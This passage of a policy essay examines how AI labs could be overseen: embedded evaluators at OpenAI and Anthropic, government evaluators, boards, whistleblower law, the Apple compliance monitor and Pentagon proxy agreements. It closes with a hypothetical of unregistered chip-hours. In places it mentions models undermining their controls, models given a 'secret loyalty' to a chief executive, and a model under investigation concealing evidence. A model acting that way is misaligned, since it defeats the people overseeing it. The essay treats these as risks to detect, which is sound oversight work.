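OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped" access. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can choose what to look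 for, but only within that run.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

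The rule on employees is partly justified, since a single casual remark may be wrong. But overseers often first hear of a problem by talking with staff. The CIA inspector general's review of the interrogation programme began that way, and an intelligence inspector general can take a sworn statement from any employee without asking the agency to vouch for it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks all four organisations are good choices, but he concludes that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

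Gyges (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. Gyges was writing a month before METR's team started work at Anthropic, and METR's frankness about the redactions is some evidence that it would not cover for the company. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could ask it to leave.

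Funding is also unsettled. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying for the work even though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

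### Government evaluators

Amodei compared his plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors work for a regulator, so the bank cannot dismiss them. The draft SAFE AI Act would bring AI labs closer to that model by placing government evaluators inside them. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

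Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggests a public-private arrangement in which the government would secure outside evaluators' access to the labs, so that they could investigate incidents and routinely oversee safety practices. The evaluators could come from organisations like METR, and a lab that disliked their findings could not shut them out.

The government already has some power over the labs. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for AI, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models without specifying its criteria. If so, government evaluators would mainly add knowledge of what happens inside a lab before it asks to release a model. They would answer to the administration, which is a drawback if the danger is that a lab's leaders and a government might misuse a model together.

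### The labs' own boards and reviews

Anthropic has an unusual body above its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, reported by Fortune that month, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They keep that control until the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment.

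The trust chooses directors and does not inspect projects, so it resembles the people an inspector general reports to more than it resembles an inspector general. It could be a good place to take complaints about the chief executive, if someone brought it the evidence.

OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee, which gained the authority in 2024 to delay a model's release until the company dealt with safety concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90 per cent for this kind of board oversight, and only one other developer, Naver of South Korea, scored above 25 per cent. OpenAI has also added checks below board level, and a model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence,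 that a model is safe enough for a given use.

These reviews can stop a model, whereas no inspector general can stop an intelligence programme. But they happen at fixed points and cover models that a team has put forward, so they would not necessarily reveal who was using an approved model or for what purpose.

### Protection for employees who speak up

By ARI's count, three states had enacted laws on labs' safety frameworks by August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also protects some whistleblowers. A lab may not stop a covered employee from reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, or punish one who does. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public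 from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The largest labs must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must tell them every month how the company is handling their report. Directors and senior officers see the reports at least every quarter, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The intelligence statute has no such exception, which is how the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard ended up waiting for her own office to act.

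However, the law covers fewer people than the urgent concern procedure, because it applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something odd in the training data probably would not qualify, and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. It is also unclear whether a secret loyalty would count as a catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's control, but a model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive may not be evading that control.

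### How they compare

| Overseer | What it may see | Whom it tells | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community inspector general | All records on programmes under the Director, compartmented or not, with some legal gaps | The Director and the intelligence committees | The president, after 30 days' notice with detailed reasons |
| Internal audit | Everything in principle, perhaps in tiers | The board | The board |
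| Safety team with Caputo's protections | Models it has to evaluate | The board | Unspecified, but not the chief executive at will |
| Outside auditor | Depends on the assurance level | The lab and the public | The lab |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | How the lab manages risk | Federal officials | The lab, if it may switch firms; the licensing body |
| Evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI | What the lab agrees to show them | The lab, and the public after redactions | The lab |
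| Government evaluator under the draft SAFE AI Act | Work inside the lab, to an extent still unsettled | The government | The government |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Models due for release | The board | The board |

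## Which of the office's powers would carry over to a private AI lab?

An AI lab could give its overseer most of an intelligence inspector general's powers, and it could protect the overseer's job more strongly than Congress can now protect an inspector general's. It would be harder to find an equivalent of Congress to receive the overseer's reports, and to keep the people who control the lab from rewriting the rules after a report they disliked.

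### Who could create the powers, and who could undo them

The powers could come from four kinds of legal instrument.

| Instrument | How it comes about | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature passes it | The legislature; officials can also fail to enforce it |
| Charter | The lab's directors and shareholders adopt it | The same people, unless the charter also requires an outsider's consent |
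| Contract | The lab signs it with the overseer or another outside party | The signatories together; the lab alone, if it is willing to pay for the breach |
| Court order | A judge imposes it after the lab loses or settles a case | The judge or a higher court; it also expires |

A charter, which sets a company's basic rules, is the easiest to adopt. Directors generally run a company as they see fit unless its charter provides otherwise, so the overseer's powers are safer in the charter than in a resolution that the board can repeal at its next meeting. But a majority of votes is often enough to amend a charter, and a few people may hold that majority, as Anthropic's co-founders do on most matters. A lab could guard against this by giving an outside body a special share that lets it veto any change in the overseer's powers.

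A lab has more freedom than the government to protect its overseer from removal. The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* covers only officials who use executive power, so a lab can still promise to remove its overseer only for misconduct, and a state legislature could probably require it to. The constitutional problem might return if Congress gave overseers government powers, such as issuing subpoenas or fines.

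### The monitor inside Apple

In July 2013 federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise ebook prices. Apple gave her little sign that it meant to change, so she ordered it to admit an outside monitor for two years. She appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and, according to MacRumors (2015), a former Justice Department inspector general.

As Apple's external compliance monitor, Michael Bromwich had powers much like those of his old job as an inspector general. He could interview any Apple employee, copy any document Apple held and make the company compile data for him. His *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (2015) describes how little he could do with these powers at first. Apple objected to most of the interviews he asked for, and he got "very little work" done in the first six months. In November 2013 he complained to Apple's board,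 and no director replied. Some of them later told him they had considered the dispute "a management matter".

Apple also had complaints, and asked the courts to disqualify Bromwich. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), recounts Apple's complaints that he had asked to interview directors within six days of his appointment, tried to deal with executives without the company's lawyers, and billed $138,432 in two weeks. The judges left him in post but confirmed a narrow reading of his job. He could assess whether Apple had suitable rules against price-fixing and taught them to its staff, but he could not investigate whether the staff obeyed them. Although the original order said "any documents", he could demand only those relevant to that task.

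One of the three judges, Jesse Furman, thought Apple had made things worse. Cote's order gave the company ten days to object to anything the monitor did and let it bring unresolved disputes to her quickly. Apple mostly ignored this procedure and then raised its complaints all at once.

The monitorship led to changes at Apple despite the company's strained relationship with Bromwich. In October 2015 the U.S. Department of Justice and Apple (2015) told Cote that neither wanted the monitorship extended. Bromwich had made more than 100 recommendations, and Apple had agreed to nearly all of them. Apple had no formal procedures for obeying competition law when the monitorship began, and it now had a full set. Bromwich could not tell whether they worked, though, because Apple would not show him how staff used them.

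Apple sometimes refused even when it had nothing to hide. For example, it resisted his questions about its music service, but what he eventually learned reflected well on the company.

### Directors whom the Pentagon approves

Foreign companies can own American defence contractors that do classified work only under an agreement that keeps the owner away from classified information. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) negotiates these agreements. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that, under one of the strictest kinds, the owner hands its voting rights to three American citizens who have security clearances and no earlier ties to either company. The owner keeps a say in only a few major decisions, such as mergers and bankruptcy.

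These proxy holders, as the agreements call them, have unusually secure jobs. DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* lets the owner remove one without the agency's permission only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The owner must notify the agency at least 20 days before filing the removal, which takes effect only once there is a qualified successor. The owner cannot change proxy holders' pay while they serve, and proxy holders must report any improper attempt to influence them. Every party, including the Pentagon, must sign any amendment, and only DCSA can end the agreement. After a serious breach, the Pentagon can cancel the company's classified contracts or revoke its clearance.

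Actual agreements differ from the template, but the protection may be even stronger in practice. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, Brower and Capito (2025), lawyers who advise investors, warn foreign owners that a director who resents being removed may tell the government that the owner is seeking improper control. They also stress that the owner may be unable to do anything if the approved directors run the company badly.

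Private owners accept outsiders they cannot freely dismiss, such as proxy holders, when their business depends on it. A lab with large classified contracts might accept an overseer on similar terms, though the overseer would only inspect the lab, whereas proxy holders run the company. A lab that earns its money from ordinary subscriptions has much less reason to accept one, unless a statute requires it.

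### Access and obstruction

A charter could give the overseer access to every compartment, along with a complete list of them. Intelligence agencies do not have to give their inspectors general such a list. The lab should build it from records that a manager can't easily keep a project out of, such as computer permissions, payroll and chip use. The board could later narrow the access by amending the charter or by defining the overseer's purpose narrowly, as happened to Bromwich. A statute would be harder to weaken than a charter. A contract can give outside evaluators similar access, but only for as long as the lab wants them.

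Judging by the government record, managers will rarely refuse access outright. They will instead say that a file is irrelevant, that another rule protects it, or that the lawyers need more time. The charter should therefore state that the overseer's access overrides the lab's confidentiality rules, and the lab's contracts with customers should allow for this access from the start.

Companies can also cite attorney-client privilege to withhold communications with their lawyers, since showing them to an outsider can forfeit that protection. Apple often cited privilege when it refused Bromwich's requests. The Justice Department pointed out that Apple's own antitrust compliance officer, Deena Said, did not face this obstacle because she was an employee. This is a good reason to make the overseer an employee of the lab.

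But Said did not see everything either. Apple keeps information about its unreleased products in something like compartments, and it told her about particular products "as necessary and appropriate". When Bromwich recommended that she have full information about all of them, Apple called this "both impracticable and unnecessary". Cote's order made Said answerable to a committee of the board but did not specify what she could see.

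A lab can make obstructing its overseer a firing offence in its employment contracts. But as in the intelligence agencies, the person who decides on punishment may have ordered the obstruction. A committee of independent directors would be a better judge, and a statute could add fines for the company.

Heavy penalties alone don't prevent obstruction. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order, but the government did not ask for more time after Apple resisted for two years. The Pentagon can ruin a contractor by revoking its clearance, but it is unlikely to do so over one missing file. Making obstruction difficult may be more useful. If the lab's computers automatically copy their logs to a store that no manager can alter, managers can't destroy them as the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes.

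### The veto and the people who hear about it

Some inquiries should wait, such as those that might alert an employee the lab suspects of spying. A charter could let the chief executive pause an inquiry, as the Director of National Intelligence can, and require written reasons within seven days. The charter could improve on the Director's veto by making the pause expire after two weeks and letting whoever receives the reasons end it sooner.

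A chief executive who dislikes an inquiry will probably ignore the overseer's requests rather than formally veto the inquiry. The charter could treat any request unanswered for ten days as a refusal, which the overseer would then report. It could also give the lab ten days to object to the overseer's conduct, so that the lab cannot save up its objections as Apple did.

Deciding whom the overseer should tell is harder. The board is the obvious choice, but Apple's directors knew about Bromwich's difficulties and thought someone else should end them. A regulator would be the closest equivalent to Congress, but only a statute can oblige a regulator to take on that role, and officials might ignore a report or misuse what they learned from it.

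Sending the overseer's reports to two different kinds of recipient, such as a state attorney general and an independent trust, would be safer than sending them to one. Each recipient adds a risk that secrets leak, so the reports should describe a problem without including code or weights. The lab's controllers could still amend this part of the charter unless one of the recipients holds the special share.

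### Complaints and money

Employees need both permission to talk to the overseer and protection from punishment for doing so. A lab can promise both in its employment contracts, but it can leave the promise out of new contracts, and an employee who suffers reprisals has to sue. Both therefore belong in a statute. California's law is a start, though it covers only staff who deal with the most serious risks.

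To avoid a delay like the one that held up the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, a lab could give every employee standing permission to take secrets to the overseer in a secure room. The lab should also test the arrangement. At Apple, Said twice arranged for a fictitious report to the compliance helpline, and both reports reached the right people, one within two hours. A lab overseer could submit a fictitious complaint about the chief executive and see who reads it.

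The office also needs money that the chief executive does not control, or it could shrink as the CIA's in-house inspectorate did. A charter could guarantee a budget, but the board could amend the guarantee or pay late. A contract that places several years' funding with an outside bank would be harder to undo.

Apple paid Bromwich by the hour, and the governments that had sued Apple had to approve the rate. He proposed $1,265, which mediation reduced to $1,000. The appeal judges thought the arrangement was "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", since every new inquiry looked like a way to earn more. A salary fixed for the whole term, like a proxy holder's, would avoid this. The overseer's budget should also include computing time, because testing a model for a secret loyalty may mean running it many thousands of times.

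### Removal

A lab can easily copy the rule that nobody may remove the overseer without 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and it can add for-cause protection. Trump's 2025 dismissals of inspectors general suggest that a determined chief executive would break the rule and that a judge might not undo the removal. Courts are also reluctant to make a company keep an employee it no longer wants, so an overseer who sued would probably win money rather than get the job back.

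The protection therefore has to work before anyone goes to court. Under the proxy template, a removal takes effect only once there is a successor. A lab could go further and keep the overseer's accounts and building pass active until the outside recipients confirm that the notice period is over. This would also close the gap that let presidents put inspectors general on leave. The controllers may be able to repeal the rule if it is only in the charter, so a lab could also put it in a contract that can't be changed without the agreement of an outside body that signed it.

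A bad overseer would be just as hard to remove. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards*, a 2018 white paper from the Defense Security Service (DCSA's predecessor), describes the agency's plan to regularly evaluate the directors it approved. The agency would withdraw its approval from any who could no longer do the job, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. A lab's outside recipients could have the same power.

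### The missing chip-hours

Suppose an AI lab runs 100,000 chips throughout June, for a total of 72 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 30). The lab keeps a register of its models and the computing each one used, and the entries for June add up to 69.84 million chip-hours. The overseer notices that 2.16 million chip-hours are missing from the register. This is 3 per cent of the total, equivalent to 3,000 chips running all month.

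The gap probably has an innocent explanation. Chips break down, training runs crash, and nobody registers every small experiment. The infrastructure team checks its records and accounts for most of the gap.

| Explanation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Chips idle or under repair | 900,000 |
| Runs that crashed and had to start again | 540,000 |
| Experiments too small for the register | 288,000 |
| Still unexplained | 432,000 |

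The remainder equals 600 chips running all month. The permissions show that they belong to HERON, a compartment with six members. HERON could be a customer's confidential project or the security team's hunt for an intruder.

In this scenario, the overseer has only a right of access. On 6 July the overseer asks for HERON's logs, and the head of infrastructure refuses because the overseer isn't on HERON's access list. The overseer cites the right to see all records, but the lab's lawyers reply that HERON involves a customer's data and that they need time to review it. The overseer appeals to the board, whose chair thinks management should decide. Nobody outside the lab is entitled to a report, and the overseer has signed a confidentiality agreement.

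On 3 August the chief executive dismisses the overseer, citing changing priorities, and the security team closes the overseer's accounts that afternoon. The overseer may eventually win some back pay. The lab deletes its logs after 60 days, so by September none remain from June, and nobody independent can find out whether HERON was harmless.

**With the full set of powers**, the overseer makes the same request on 6 July, but the lab has ten days to answer, and copies of the logs are already in the protected store. On 16 July the head of infrastructure refuses. The overseer reports this to the independent directors, who can punish obstruction. The next day the chief executive pauses the inquiry for 14 days and must explain the pause to the state attorney general and the independent trust by 24 July. The chief executive says that HERON is a confidential project for a customer.

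An engineer on HERON hears this and tells the overseer, through the protected channel, that there is no customer. The overseer informs both recipients, and the pause expires on 31 July. On 3 August the chief executive gives notice of dismissal, accusing the overseer of mishandling confidential data. The dismissal cannot take effect before 2 September, and only if the recipients agree that the charge is true and a successor is ready. The chief executive can't amend the charter in the meantime, because the trust holds the special share and refuses its consent.

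The overseer keeps working, and on 5 August the office's engineers open the logs. They show that the lab's strongest model has been getting extra training under HERON for the chief executive's personal use. The result might be an ambitious office assistant that someone was embarrassed to register, or a model trained to put the chief executive's wishes above the lab's rules. The engineers can now examine the training data and test the model to find out which. If HERON had been for a customer, the overseer could have read the contract, entered HERON in the register under its code name and closed the inquiry.

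Even with all these powers, counting chip-hours would catch only some projects. Giving a model a secret loyalty might take far less computing than HERON used, or someone could do it inside a registered run. So the overseer would also have to inspect a sample of registered runs, including those whose figures add up.

### Objections to a lab overseer

An overseer who can see everything would be a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service, but the office does not need to hold everything at once. It could routinely see the list of compartments and the computing records, and open a compartment's files only during an inquiry, in the lab's own secure rooms and with a second person present. It could test models on the lab's computers without taking a copy of the weights. The chief executive and a few system administrators may already be able to see everything, with nobody checking how they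 use that access. Some extra risk would remain, because a spy could use the list of compartments to work out where to look.

The lab might also win over its overseer. Bromwich praised Said's hard work, but he noticed that she called some of Apple's managers her "mentors". In May 2015 she emailed the company's top executives in support of its complaints about him. Apple replied that one email proved little. Bromwich answered that he would find this easier to accept if anyone could name a time she had disagreed with the company. He blamed how Apple had set up the job. The company had hired a fairly junior lawyer who did not specialise in competition law, and she reported to the chief compliance officer, who consulted a director about her pay and evaluation.

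A lab could avoid some of this by choosing a senior person with no earlier ties to it, fixing the salary in advance and banning the overseer from working for the lab afterwards. An overseer who is too independent can also do harm. Apple was right that Bromwich should not have tried to bypass its lawyers, so the lab also needs a quick way to complain about its overseer.

A third worry is that the overseer would not understand what the lab's engineers were doing. Bromwich's whole task concerned competition law, but he was not an expert in it and brought in a specialist at a proposed $1,025 an hour. The Defense Security Service planned to judge whether a board as a whole had the right mix of skills, rather than expect every director to have all of them. A lab overseer could also rely on specialist staff, but would have to pay them well enough to compete with the labs. AI models could do some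 of the reading, but not the models under investigation, since one with a secret loyalty might conceal the evidence.

Finally, staff may hide more if they know that someone is looking. When Bromwich asked Apple to keep better records of when its leaders discussed competition law, the company objected that this would "chill discussion of these issues". He thought Apple was exaggerating, but some people certainly would move awkward conversations from email to the telephone. They would find it harder to hide the use of 600 chips. The overseer should rely as far as possible on records that the lab needs anyway, such as computing logs, permissions and invoices, because falsifying those takes more people, any of whom might report it.
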